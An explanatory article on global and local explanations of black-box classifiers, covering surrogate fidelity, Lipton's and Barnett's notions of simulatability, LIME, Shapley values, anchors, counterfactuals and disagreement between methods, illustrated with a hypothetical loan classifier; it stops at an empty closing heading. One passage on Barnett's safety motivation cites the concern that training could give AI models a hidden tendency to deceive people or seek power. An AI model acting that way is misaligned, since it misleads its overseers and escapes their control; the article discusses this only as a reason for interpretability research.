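# Global and local explanations of a classifier, and how to test its transparency with a surrogate model

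## Global explanations, local explanations and the meaning of "transparent"

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and not spam, and a lender's classifier sorts loan applications into approve and refuse. Most modern classifiers come from machine learning, in which a training procedure fits the program to past examples and nobody writes its rules by hand. The resulting program can be hard to follow, even for the people who built it. Researchers can try to explain it in two ways. A global explanation summarises how the classifier decides over its whole range of inputs. A local explanation gives the reasons it put one particular input in its class.

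Explanations matter most when the classifier is a black box, which means that people can observe its outputs but its workings are secret or too complex to follow. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because the company behind it keeps the method secret. A large neural network is opaque even to someone who can see every weight, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of them.

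A common way to describe a black box is to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to reproduce the black box's outputs. The surrogate is usually a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a class), a short list of if-then rules, or a linear model (a weighted sum of the input features). Two scores apply to the surrogate and are easily confused. Accuracy is the share of inputs x for which a model gives the true label y. Fidelity is the share of inputs for which the surrogate's class, s(x), equals the black box's class, b(x). Guidotti and colleagues compute fidelity the same way as accuracy, but with the black box's outputs in place of the true labels.

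Accuracy and fidelity also require different data. Measuring the accuracy of a lender's decisions requires knowing which applicants would have repaid, and the lender never finds this out about the people it turned away. Fidelity can be measured with only a set of inputs and the black box's decisions on them.

### A loan classifier

A hypothetical lender's classifier uses three facts about each applicant: whether their income is stable, whether their debt is high or low, and their age. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 have a stable income. The classifier approves all of these except the 50 who are both in high debt and under 25. It refuses the 400 applicants without a stable income, whatever their debt or age.

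| Age | Stable income, low debt | Stable income, high debt | No stable income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 80 approved | 50 refused | 70 refused | 200 |
| 25 and over | 370 approved | 100 approved | 330 refused | 800 |
| Total | 450 | 150 | 400 | 1,000 |

That makes 550 approvals and 450 refusals. Suppose the lender keeps the rule secret, so an outsider sees only applications and decisions.

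The shortest useful global explanation is "stable income is approved", with the understanding that the classifier refuses everyone else. Used as a surrogate, this rule matches the classifier on 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 95 per cent. Its accuracy could be quite different. Suppose that all 50 young debtors would have repaid and that the classifier is right about everybody else. The classifier's accuracy is then 95 per cent. The rule differs from the classifier on exactly those 50 people, so its accuracy is 100 per cent while its fidelity is still 95 per cent. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) recommends scoring global explanations on both fidelity and accuracy, on the view that an explanation is itself a model.

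Take one of the 50, an applicant aged 23 with a stable income and high debt. A local explanation of the refusal is that the applicant has high debt and is under 25, and that the classifier would have approved the same application if the debt had been low or the applicant had been 25 or over. For this person, the explanation is true and complete. It leaves out income, even though lack of a stable income accounts for 400 of the 450 refusals, because the classifier would have refused this applicant with or without a stable income. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a widely used method for explaining single predictions, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin point out that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

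A complete global explanation would contain every local one. For the loan classifier, the global explanation is a decision tree with three tests. The classifier first checks income and refuses applicants whose income is not stable. It then checks the remaining applicants' debt and approves those whose debt is not high. Finally, it checks age, refusing applicants under 25 and approving the rest. The path an applicant follows through the tree is the local explanation for that applicant's result.

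*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the SIR model of epidemics as an example of a full global explanation. The model consists of a few differential equations, with rates at which people pass from one state to the next, and a reader can use it to simulate an outbreak under any rates they choose. Few real classifiers have such a short complete description. A comparable explanation is usually unavailable for a complex black box, but local explanations remain feasible, in the book's words, "in somewhat sound ways". According to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), people tend to explain case by case because a global account has to relate all of a model's predictions to one another, which is very hard.

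### Who needs which explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that a classifier needs no explanation if its mistakes are harmless or its problem is well studied and tested in real use. They give sorting post by postal code as an example. In their view, explanation is needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. A lender, for instance, may want a classifier to be fair as well as accurate but have no formula for fairness to train it on, so someone has to look at how the classifier decides. They suggest that global understanding is useful for scientific work and detecting bias, and that local understanding helps justify a specific decision, for example by explaining why a particular loan application failed.

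A developer mostly has global questions, such as whether the classifier has learned the intended pattern or some accident of the training data. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells a medical case in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively, but a triage tool built on the model would have given them low priority. A developer would be unlikely to notice the fault from one patient's low score, since many patients have low scores for good reasons, but could see it in the direction of the asthma effect across all patients. Similarly, the lender's developer might ask why debt counts against only young applicants.

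An auditor wants to know whether the classifier treats groups of people differently. In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program that made no reference to ethnicity. Guidotti and colleagues recount that the program still discriminated against ethnic minorities, through surnames and places of birth. An explanation of one rejection might have mentioned a birthplace, but establishing the pattern would have required comparing many rejections. For the loan classifier, the auditor needs a global explanation detailed enough to include the age rule, and "stable income is approved" is too short to do so.

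A person who has been refused a loan has a local question, usually about what would have changed the outcome and whether there is anything to dispute. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines local interpretability as understanding the result on a specific input and on small deviations from it, which covers this question. Lipton, writing about European rules that would let people contest automated decisions, sets two conditions for a useful explanation: it must make clear claims that could turn out false, and there must be some way to challenge those claims and have the decision changed if they are false. The young debtor's explanation meets the first condition, since age and debt are matters of record. If the lender's file lists a debt that the applicant has already paid off, the applicant can prove it, but the lender decides whether to change the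 decision. The global summary would only confuse this applicant, who has a stable income but was refused the loan.

### Lipton's simulatability

People call a classifier transparent when they can understand it without a separate explanation, but they mean different things by "understand". Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers routinely declared their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. He distinguished three levels at which a model might be transparent. Simulatability means that a person can take in the entire model at once. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as "debt is high" does in the loan tree. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it has been proven to settle on a single solution. Such proofs exist for linear models but mostly not for deep neural networks.

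In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel divides transparency differently, into knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that carries it out, and of how that code ran on particular hardware and data. A programmer at the lender could have the first two and still be unable to reconstruct what happened to Tuesday's applications. Later work on classifiers has tended to adopt Lipton's scheme, though. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models meant to be readable, still sorts them by his three levels and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

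Simulatability is the strictest of Lipton's levels of transparency and the one that leads to a test. He proposed that for a model to be fully understood, a person should be able to take the input data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the prediction. He noted that this definition leaves two points unresolved.

A model can be too large for anyone to hold in mind even when each prediction takes little work. A decision tree that is 20 questions deep can have 2^20 end points, a little over a million, but any one input passes through only 20 questions. Lipton therefore allowed for two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a prediction.

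The other unsettled point is the word "reasonable", which he admitted is subjective. He thought human capacity is limited enough that the disagreement could span only several orders of magnitude. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), which equates simulatability with a global grasp of the whole model, also makes the required simplicity depend on the user. So no family of models is transparent by nature. A linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree may be harder to simulate than a compact neural network.

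### Barnett's two kinds of simulatability

In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety writer Matthew Barnett argued that Lipton's definition is too strict. If a person can step through a model's procedure in reasonable time and reach the same output, that person can perform the task as well as the model does, so no model that meets the definition can be better than a human. Barnett's example is Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that chooses a move by playing out many possible continuations and counting which moves tend to lead to wins. People understand the method well, but no human can work through that many continuations during a game. A strong program that uses it is therefore not simulatable in Lipton's sense, and the definition labels it uninterpretable.

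He addressed this by splitting the idea in two. Decision simulatability means that a person can follow the algorithm's steps and get the same output for any input. Theory simulatability means that a person can study the algorithm for a few hours, lose access to it, and then carry it out with a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Removing access prevents the person from copying out a table of weights, so they have to rely on what they know about how the algorithm makes its decisions. Monte Carlo tree search is theory simulatable because a person can learn the procedure in an afternoon and then carry it out, though very slowly. A neural network is not, because after hours of studying its weights a person would still have nothing to write down.

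The loan classifier has both decision simulatability and theory simulatability. A clerk who has its three questions can reach its decision in seconds, and a clerk who read them yesterday can do the same from memory. A clerk who has the million-leaf tree can easily reproduce each decision with only 20 answers per application, but could not do so from memory. Neither property implies the other, since the huge tree has only decision simulatability and Monte Carlo tree search has only theory simulatability.

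Barnett preferred theory simulatability for reasons of safety. He wrote that accounts of single decisions suit present-day researchers, who want to extract the reasoning behind an output. In the long term, he cared less about why a system made a given decision than about knowing that it was not running "bad cognitive policies", meaning harmful general ways of deciding. An engineer could explain a thousand harmless decisions one at a time without ruling out such policies. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has since given a related reason for looking inside AI models: training might produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power, which is hard to detect from outside.

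The argument is persuasive when the harm comes from a system's general policy, but weaker when the harm is confined to a rare kind of input. General accounts are short because they leave things out, and they may leave out the rule that matters. Someone who had learned only that the loan classifier approves applicants with stable income would understand it fairly well in general but wouldn't know about its rule for young debtors, which one local explanation would reveal.

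### Objections and replies

Barnett claims that a simulatable model can be no better than a human. A commenter objected that training might discover a very simple way to model the data that no human had thought of but that people could easily step through. Such a model would be both superhuman and simulatable, though the commenter added that deep learning does not work like this. The objection is right, but it only narrows Barnett's argument. A four-line lending rule that beat every loan officer would be easy to simulate once someone had written it down. Lipton's definition does exclude a system whose advantage over people comes from the quantity of calculation, as it does in Monte Carlo tree search.

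A more basic objection was that every program is simulatable. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can run anything written in an ordinary programming language, and a person with enough time and scratch paper can do whatever a Turing machine does. By that standard, a neural network is as simulatable as tree search. Barnett accepted the premise but said he meant something narrower, for which "practically simulatable" might be a better name. After an hour studying the weights of an image classifier, a person with pen and paper will classify test images badly, but after an hour studying tree search, they can use it to play a game. This reply works, but it relies on a time limit, so theory simulatability also needs a standard for what counts as "reasonable".

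The same commenter thought the natural distinction was compressibility, meaning that an algorithm is transparent if it has a short description that a person can take away. Barnett agreed that the ideas were close and left open whether they differed. A further comment identified a difference. The usual formal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces some data, even if no one can find that program. A long table of random-looking digits may come from a short formula and a starting number, which makes it highly compressible, but a person who studies it for an afternoon will see only digits. The comment proposed a measure that also counts time, known as Kt complexity, which is the smallest value of len(p) + log(t) over all programs p that produce the data in t steps. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the running time adds as much to the measure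 as one extra bit of program. A systematic search through all programs needs roughly 2 to the power of len(p), multiplied by t, steps to reach p and run it, and the logarithm of that number is len(p) + log(t). A low value therefore means that a short description exists and that a search can find it. People do not study by exhaustive search, so Kt complexity is only an analogy for what a person can learn in a few hours, not a way to measure it.

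Researchers commonly present decision trees as the readable alternative to neural networks, but a commenter observed that nobody could operate a large one from memory after studying it, because they would forget the questions and their order. Barnett agreed that small trees are interpretable and large ones much less so. He said this is why tree regularisation, a training method that steers a network towards behaviour that a decision tree can imitate, penalises large trees. The commenter replied that a hard task such as image classification will yield only large trees, even with the penalty. Barnett conceded that the method does not deliver both a network's performance and an understandable account of it, but defended it as one approach towards that goal. Under theory simulatability, as in Lipton's account, a model's type therefore does not determine whether it is transparent, and its size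 matters a great deal.

The last objection was that someone who has the training data, the training algorithm and the rule for setting the starting weights could in principle retrain the network by hand and then use it, which would make the network theory simulatable after all. The random starting weights don't prevent this, because computers generate them from a seed number by a fixed procedure. Barnett gave two answers. First, the person in his scenario starts with a blank sheet, so they would have to have memorised the seed and the whole training set, including the labels. Second, retraining the network by hand would show that the training procedure is transparent, but the aim was to understand the model it produces. The second answer is better because it would hold even for someone with a perfect memory, who would finish with the weights but still not understand what they do.

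Barnett closed by saying that he had never intended a precise definition. He had in mind the question "could I operate this algorithm on a piece of paper", asked after a period of study.

### The surrogate test

A person who spends a few hours with a classifier forms a mental model, a set of beliefs about how it decides, and uses those beliefs to predict what it will do. For any complex classifier, the mental model is much smaller than the program. A fitted surrogate is the same kind of model, written in code. Barnett suggested taking a known interpretable algorithm and plotting how well it can approximate a given neural network. Under the surrogate test, a classifier is transparent to the extent that a simple enough stand-in, whether a mental model or a fitted surrogate, can predict what it will do.

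This is a weaker requirement than theory simulatability, but the test gives a numerical result. Barnett noted that a person who has a tree fitted to a network can infer only approximately what the network will decide and cannot follow the network's actual procedure.

In the test, an observer first studies the classifier's decisions, or an explanation of them, within a fixed limit on complexity. The tester then takes away the classifier and its records, gives the observer inputs that were not part of the study, and writes down the observer's predictions. Finally, the tester runs the classifier on the same inputs and compares the share of matching predictions with a pass mark set in advance. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no agreed protocol for measuring simulatability. Its survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about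 a formula's output, while earlier work had measured how far people's estimates were from a model's true output. The tester must therefore make and report four choices.

1. The observer may be a small program, a person or a language model. With people, expertise matters, and Guidotti and colleagues remark that domain experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model to a small one. A credit analyst and a first-time borrower could get different results from the same classifier.

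2. The complexity allowed sets how elaborate the stand-in may be. For programs, researchers usually cap the depth of a tree, the number of non-zero weights in a linear model or the length of a rule. For people the corresponding limit is study time, along with what they may keep in front of them. A surrogate of the loan classifier that may use only one question does best to use the one about income, and it agrees with the classifier on 95 per cent of applicants. With three questions in sequence it can agree on all of them.

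3. The inputs decide what the score is about. In forward simulation the observer predicts the output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation the observer has seen an input with its output and predicts what happens after a change to it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used both with human subjects; Doshi-Velez and Kim had framed the counterfactual task the other way round, as finding the change that would produce a desired output. The mix of inputs counts as well. On the 800 applicants aged 25 and over, "stable income is approved" agrees with the classifier every time. A score also holds only for inputs like those in the test, and a change in their mix or kind between testing and use, which statisticians call distribution shift, can make it out of date.

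4. The pass mark is the level of agreement that counts as transparent. When a commenter asked Barnett whether a tree that agreed with a network most of the time was good enough, the commenter's own guess was that it depended on how people meant to use the result. A mark of 90 per cent would pass the one-line summary of the loan classifier, and a mark of 99 per cent would fail it. Where the purpose is to judge an explanation, the mark can apply to the simulatability gain instead, which is the observer's prediction accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. An observer who already guessed 93 per cent of the loan decisions correctly and reached 95 after reading the summary would have gained two percentage points from it.

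## Building a local explanation of one decision

It was easy to explain why the classifier refused the 23-year-old applicant because the lender's rule was visible. An outsider who sees only applications and decisions has to infer the reasons from the classifier's behaviour, usually by submitting altered copies of the application and noting which ones the classifier approves. Some methods turn the results into a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Others produce a rule giving conditions under which the decision stays the same, or an altered application that would reverse it. The surrogate test depends on how much a reader can predict from each kind of explanation.

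### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small surrogate to the black box's behaviour around one input. LIME uses only the black box's outputs, so it works on any classifier.

1. Break the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. Each part becomes a switch, set to 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is missing.
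2. Make altered copies of the input by turning off switches at random.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output, which is usually the probability of a class.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, using only a few of the switches. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Write b for the black box and s for the surrogate. The explanation of an input x is the surrogate that minimises

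L(b, s, π) + Ω(s), where L(b, s, π) = Σ π(z) · (b(z) − s(z))².

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(s) penalises complexity, and in the original version it is zero for a surrogate with at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other. Finding the exact best set of K switches takes too much computation, so LIME chooses them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

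A reader can use the coefficients to predict roughly what will happen if part of the input changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes an experiment with a deliberately bad classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs. All the wolves had snow behind them, and none of the huskies did. Graduate students looked at ten of the classifier's predictions, first without explanations and then with the image patches that LIME had picked out. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25 out of 27, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

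The researchers also ran LIME on simple models whose important features they already knew, and it recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. They acknowledged that the switches may be unable to express the reason for a decision. For example, no set of patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They also acknowledged that a straight-line surrogate will fit badly if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input.

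### The choice of neighbourhood

The neighbourhood is the set of inputs near x over which the explanation is meant to hold, and changing it can change the main reason given for a decision. The young debtor's application has three switches: stable income, high debt and age under 25. They can be combined in eight ways, of which the classifier approves three. With approval coded as 1 and refusal as 0, a linear fit that counts all eight equally is

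output = 0.25 + 0.75 (stable income) − 0.25 (high debt) − 0.25 (under 25).

Income has three times the weight of debt or youth, although it had nothing to do with this refusal. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives the right decision for seven of the eight combinations. For the young debtor, whose refusal it was supposed to explain, it gives exactly 0.5, which doesn't determine a decision.

A second fit uses only the original application and the three that differ from it in one feature. Its weights are 0 for income, −1 for debt and −1 for youth, with a constant of 2. This fit is exact on all four applications and gives the true reasons for the refusal. It can be wrong about applications that differ more from the original. It predicts approval for all 330 applicants aged 25 and over who have no stable income, but the classifier refuses all of them.

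LIME's distance weights produce a fit between these two. Suppose that LIME queries all eight combinations and that each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by w, which is exp(−1/σ²) if D² is the number of changed features. The coefficients are then 1 − p² for income and −p² for each of the others, where p = 1/(1 + w). Setting w to 1 gives the first fit, and letting it approach 0 gives the second. Income's coefficient stops being the largest in magnitude when w drops below about 0.41, which corresponds to a kernel width of about 1.07. A common default width is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, or 1.30 here. It gives coefficients of 0.59, −0.41 and −0.41, so an analyst who kept the default would report income as the most important feature.

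Real classifiers show the same effect. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) points out that for tables of numbers, LIME draws its samples from the whole range of the data, wherever x is, and relies on the distance weights to make the fit local. In the paper's two-dimensional toy problem, LIME drew similar boundaries for three widely separated inputs, even though the black box's boundary ran in a different direction near each of them. Globally important features had masked the ones that mattered near each input.

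Their remedy was to sample around the decision boundary. The method expands a sphere around x until it finds an input that the black box puts in the other class. It then draws the surrogate's training points from a second sphere centred on that input, so that they are likely to include both classes. They tested this on random forests, which combine many decision trees, and scored each surrogate on how well it separated the forest's two classes close to x. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. On credit-card default data, standard LIME averaged 0.67, LIME with a narrower kernel 0.70, and the boundary method 0.85. On tennis results, narrowing the kernel lowered LIME's score from 0.85 to 0.83, while the boundary method scored 0.98.

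Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, treated the choice of neighbourhood as part of a trade-off between simplicity, high fidelity and wide coverage, meaning that the surrogate holds over a large region. Reducing the coverage makes the other two easier to achieve, since a small piece of a curved boundary is nearly straight. But even a perfect explanation of a tiny region is of little use, and checking it against records takes a lot of data because few real cases fall inside the region. For the loan classifier, the three-question tree has full coverage and fidelity but is the most complex explanation. The rule "Stable income is approved" gives up some fidelity for simplicity, and the single-change fit gives up coverage.

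Poyiadzi and colleagues doubted that any one neighbourhood size is right. They fitted surrogates to a neural network around a single input at a range of radii and found that one coefficient was positive for the largest region and negative for the smaller ones. An analyst who saw only one fit could report that the feature counted for or against the prediction, depending on the radius. The researchers proposed showing users the fits across the whole range of radii, so that they can see where the coefficients settle and where they change sign.

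### Non-linear surrogates

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) tried to improve on LIME by replacing its linear surrogate with a regression spline, which joins straight pieces at bends and can include interactions between features. They also changed the sampling, drawing the training points from a ball around x, as in LEMON, an earlier method that keeps the linear surrogate. They compared their method with LIME and LEMON on five datasets, three types of black box and six kernel widths, measuring the typical gap between the surrogate's predicted probability and the black box's.

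On average, the spline method's error was 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's and 32 per cent lower than LEMON's. LEMON alone cut LIME's error by 47 per cent, so better sampling accounts for much of the improvement and the spline's bends account for the rest. The gains varied widely. For a random forest on credit data with the narrowest kernel, the error fell from 0.092 with LIME to 0.045 with LEMON and 0.018 with the spline. For a neural network on the same data with a kernel width of 1, it fell only from 0.269 with LIME to 0.250 with LEMON and 0.234 with the spline. In a few cases LEMON did better than the spline method. The test points came from the same kind of ball that LEMON and the spline method train on, which gives both an advantage over LIME.

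*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses a different surrogate, a neural decision tree. The method fits an ordinary decision tree to the neighbourhood, replaces its hard yes-or-no splits with gradual ones, and then adjusts all the splits together, as in training a neural network. The paper measures fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogate reproduces. On California house prices, R² was 0.297 with a linear surrogate, 0.890 with an ordinary tree and 0.960 with the neural tree. The neural tree beat the linear surrogate on seven of eight datasets. The exception was house prices in Ames, Iowa, where the linear surrogate scored 0.865 and the neural tree 0.713.

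More flexible surrogates can also be harder to read. The loan classifier's whole rule is income × (1 − debt × youth), with each feature coded as 0 or 1. A surrogate that can multiply features would match the classifier on all eight combinations, so there would be no need to choose between the two linear fits. But it would not give one number per feature, and a reader would have to work through the interaction to make a prediction.

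### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In a feature attribution, the features are the players, and the quantity to divide is the difference between the black box's output for x and its output for some reference input. Let F be the set of all features, and let v(S) be the output when the features in a subset S have their values from x and the rest have their values from the reference. The Shapley value of feature i is

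φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i switches from its reference value to its value in x. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S switch before i does. The formula therefore averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch.

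This explanation compares the young debtor with an older applicant who has a stable income and low debt, whom the classifier approves. Income is the same for both, so its Shapley value is 0. Debt and youth cause the refusal only in combination, so whichever is changed second to match the young debtor accounts for the whole drop from 1 to 0. Each comes second in half of the orderings, so each has a value of −1/2.

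The reference can also be an older applicant with low debt and no stable income, whom the classifier refuses. Gaining a stable income then raises the output from 0 to 1 unless debt and youth have both already switched. Both have switched first in two of the six orderings, so income gets 4/6, or 2/3. Debt and youth each get −1/3, because each lowers the output only when it switches last. The three values sum to 0, which is correct because the classifier refuses both applicants.

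Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the main argument for using Shapley values. They showed that, among all explanations that add up one number per feature, including LIME's, only Shapley values meet three requirements. The numbers must add up to the black box's output for x. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall. Their version, SHAP, starts from the average output over the data instead of the output for a single reference input. For the lender that average is 0.55, the approval rate, so the young debtor's values would sum to −0.55.

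They also showed that LIME's regression gives Shapley values with a particular set of distance weights. This holds for the loan classifier. Fitting all eight combinations with equal weights gave 0.75, −0.25 and −0.25. The Shapley weighting forces an exact fit when all or none of the features come from the young debtor. With three features, it weights the other six combinations equally, and the regression then gives 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3.

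The mathematical guarantee covers how the total is divided, so a reader can easily go wrong when using Shapley values to predict the effect of a single change. Paying off the debt would secure the loan, though its value of −1/2 might suggest that this would move the applicant only halfway to approval. The classifier refuses this applicant with or without the stable income, though the income's value of 2/3 might suggest that losing it would make the result worse. A reader can reliably recover only the overall difference between x and the reference from Shapley values.

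### Anchors and counterfactual explanations

The researchers who introduced LIME proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule about some of the input's features. When the rule applies, the black box almost always gives the same class, whatever the other features are. For the young debtor, the anchor is "high debt and under 25", and the classifier refuses everyone who fits it. A reader can use the rule to predict the decision for any applicant it covers, but it gives no information about other applicants.

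The user decides how strict "almost always" should be. For example, one approved applicant is aged 40 and has a stable income and low debt. The rule "stable income" holds for 550 of the 600 applicants it covers, or 91.7 per cent, so it would pass a 90 per cent standard but fail a 95 per cent one. Adding "low debt" makes the rule hold for everyone it covers, but it then covers only 450 applicants. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list anchors among the variants of LIME and note that anchors can work poorly when the black box has complex outputs.

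A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received one on £45,000. In their definition, some variables change, the others stay the same, and the result is different. Ideally the change is as small as possible. They proposed the idea in response to a debate over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. A counterfactual can help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the company having to reveal how its system works.

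The smallest change is not always the most useful. Paying off the debt or turning 25 would reverse the young debtor's refusal, but the debtor can only wait to turn 25. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by how easily a person could make the change. Some refusals have no single-feature counterfactual. For example, an applicant under 25 with high debt and no stable income would need to gain a stable income and either pay off the debt or turn 25.

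A counterfactual supports a precise prediction about one altered application and very little else. If the young debtor learns that low debt would have secured the loan, they might pay off the debt but also leave a steady job before applying again. The classifier would refuse the new application. This would not contradict the counterfactual, because its prediction applied only if everything else stayed the same.

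### Instability between runs

A loan application with three yes-or-no features has only eight versions, so an explainer can query them all and give the same explanation on every run. With 30 such features there are more than a billion versions, so the explainer has to sample them at random, and two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Poyiadzi and colleagues showed this variation by fitting 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh draw of 200 points, and plotting the spread of the coefficients alongside their average.

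Flexible surrogates can make the problem worse. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated each explanation with new random samples and measured the similarity of the resulting feature weights, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Linear surrogates scored at least 0.98 on every dataset. On images of handwritten digits, the neural tree raised R² from 0.243 to 0.577, but its similarity score was 0.816. They argue that this variation reflects the tree's greater expressive power and may increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. However, a person who receives the result of a single run cannot tell whether it was one of the better ones.

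A claim that an explanation method is stable or unstable means little unless the similarity measure is also given. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, studied a related weakness, in which a trivial rewording of the input changes the explanation. In one example, changing "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description of heartburn left "heartburn" as the top word, but most of the words below it moved or dropped out. The similarity of the two explanations was 0.10 on a measure that checks whether each position in the ranking holds the same word, but 0.90 on one that looks at the overlap between the two sets of words and gives more weight to the important ones.

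### Disagreement between methods

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision, even when sampling noise is negligible. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal. Of the 25, 24 thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. They compared the top features, their order and their signs.

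Krishna and colleagues based measures on these habits. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both. They then applied six explanation methods to several models, using enough samples for the explanations to stabilize. The methods were LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each input.

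On the COMPAS data about reoffending, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when ranking individual pixels.

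In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked people how they dealt with disagreements between explanation methods in their work. They report that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know what to do, but this figure is based on only 14 people. Seven had a personal rule, such as choosing a favourite method, five had no answer, and two said they would measure something like fidelity.

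A common reply is that the methods are answering different questions, so that their answers need not match. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution depends on choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with and which nearby inputs count. In their view, it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct until these choices are stated. The young debtor's refusal now has five attributions, all calculated without error:

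| Attribution | Stable income | High debt | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, all eight combinations equally | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Linear fit, default kernel width | 0.59 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Linear fit, at most one feature changed | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley, against an older approved applicant with low debt | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley, against an older refused applicant with low debt and no stable income | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

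The first row describes how the classifier treats applications in general, and the third describes how a single change would affect this application. The fourth explains why the young debtor was refused when a particular older applicant was approved. The last row explains why two different applicants were both refused, though few people would ask this.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why attribution methods disagree. Features can interact, so that one feature's effect depends on the value of another. Features can also be correlated, and some methods credit a feature with the effects of the features it correlates with. *GRANITE* divides the data into regions where interaction and correlation are both weak, so that the methods agree. This works for the loan classifier. Among applicants under 25 with a stable income, only debt affects the decision,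 and a linear fit and a Shapley comparison both give high debt a value of −1.

The reply works for disagreements like those in the table, but not for all disagreements. Two runs of one method with the same settings address the same question, so the reply cannot explain why their results differ. When LIME's boundary runs in the wrong direction close to the input, as Laugel and colleagues found, the explanation is inaccurate. The reply also assumes that the reader knows which question the method was answering, but a bar chart of feature weights looks the same whichever row of the table it shows. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) observes that the form of an explanation does not settle what it claims, so its purpose has to.

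*XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement between explanations as a source of insight into the model and proposes displaying rules and attributions side by side so that users can investigate the differences. That suits a developer, who can run several methods, but a loan applicant normally gets one explanation, which the lender chooses. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that different algorithms produce different counterfactuals for the same credit applicant and warns that a bank could choose among them to hide discrimination. In the example, the lender could truthfully tell each of the 50 young debtors with a stable income that low debt would have secured the loan, without revealing that the classifier approves older applicants with the same income and debt.

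## Building a global explanation of all decisions

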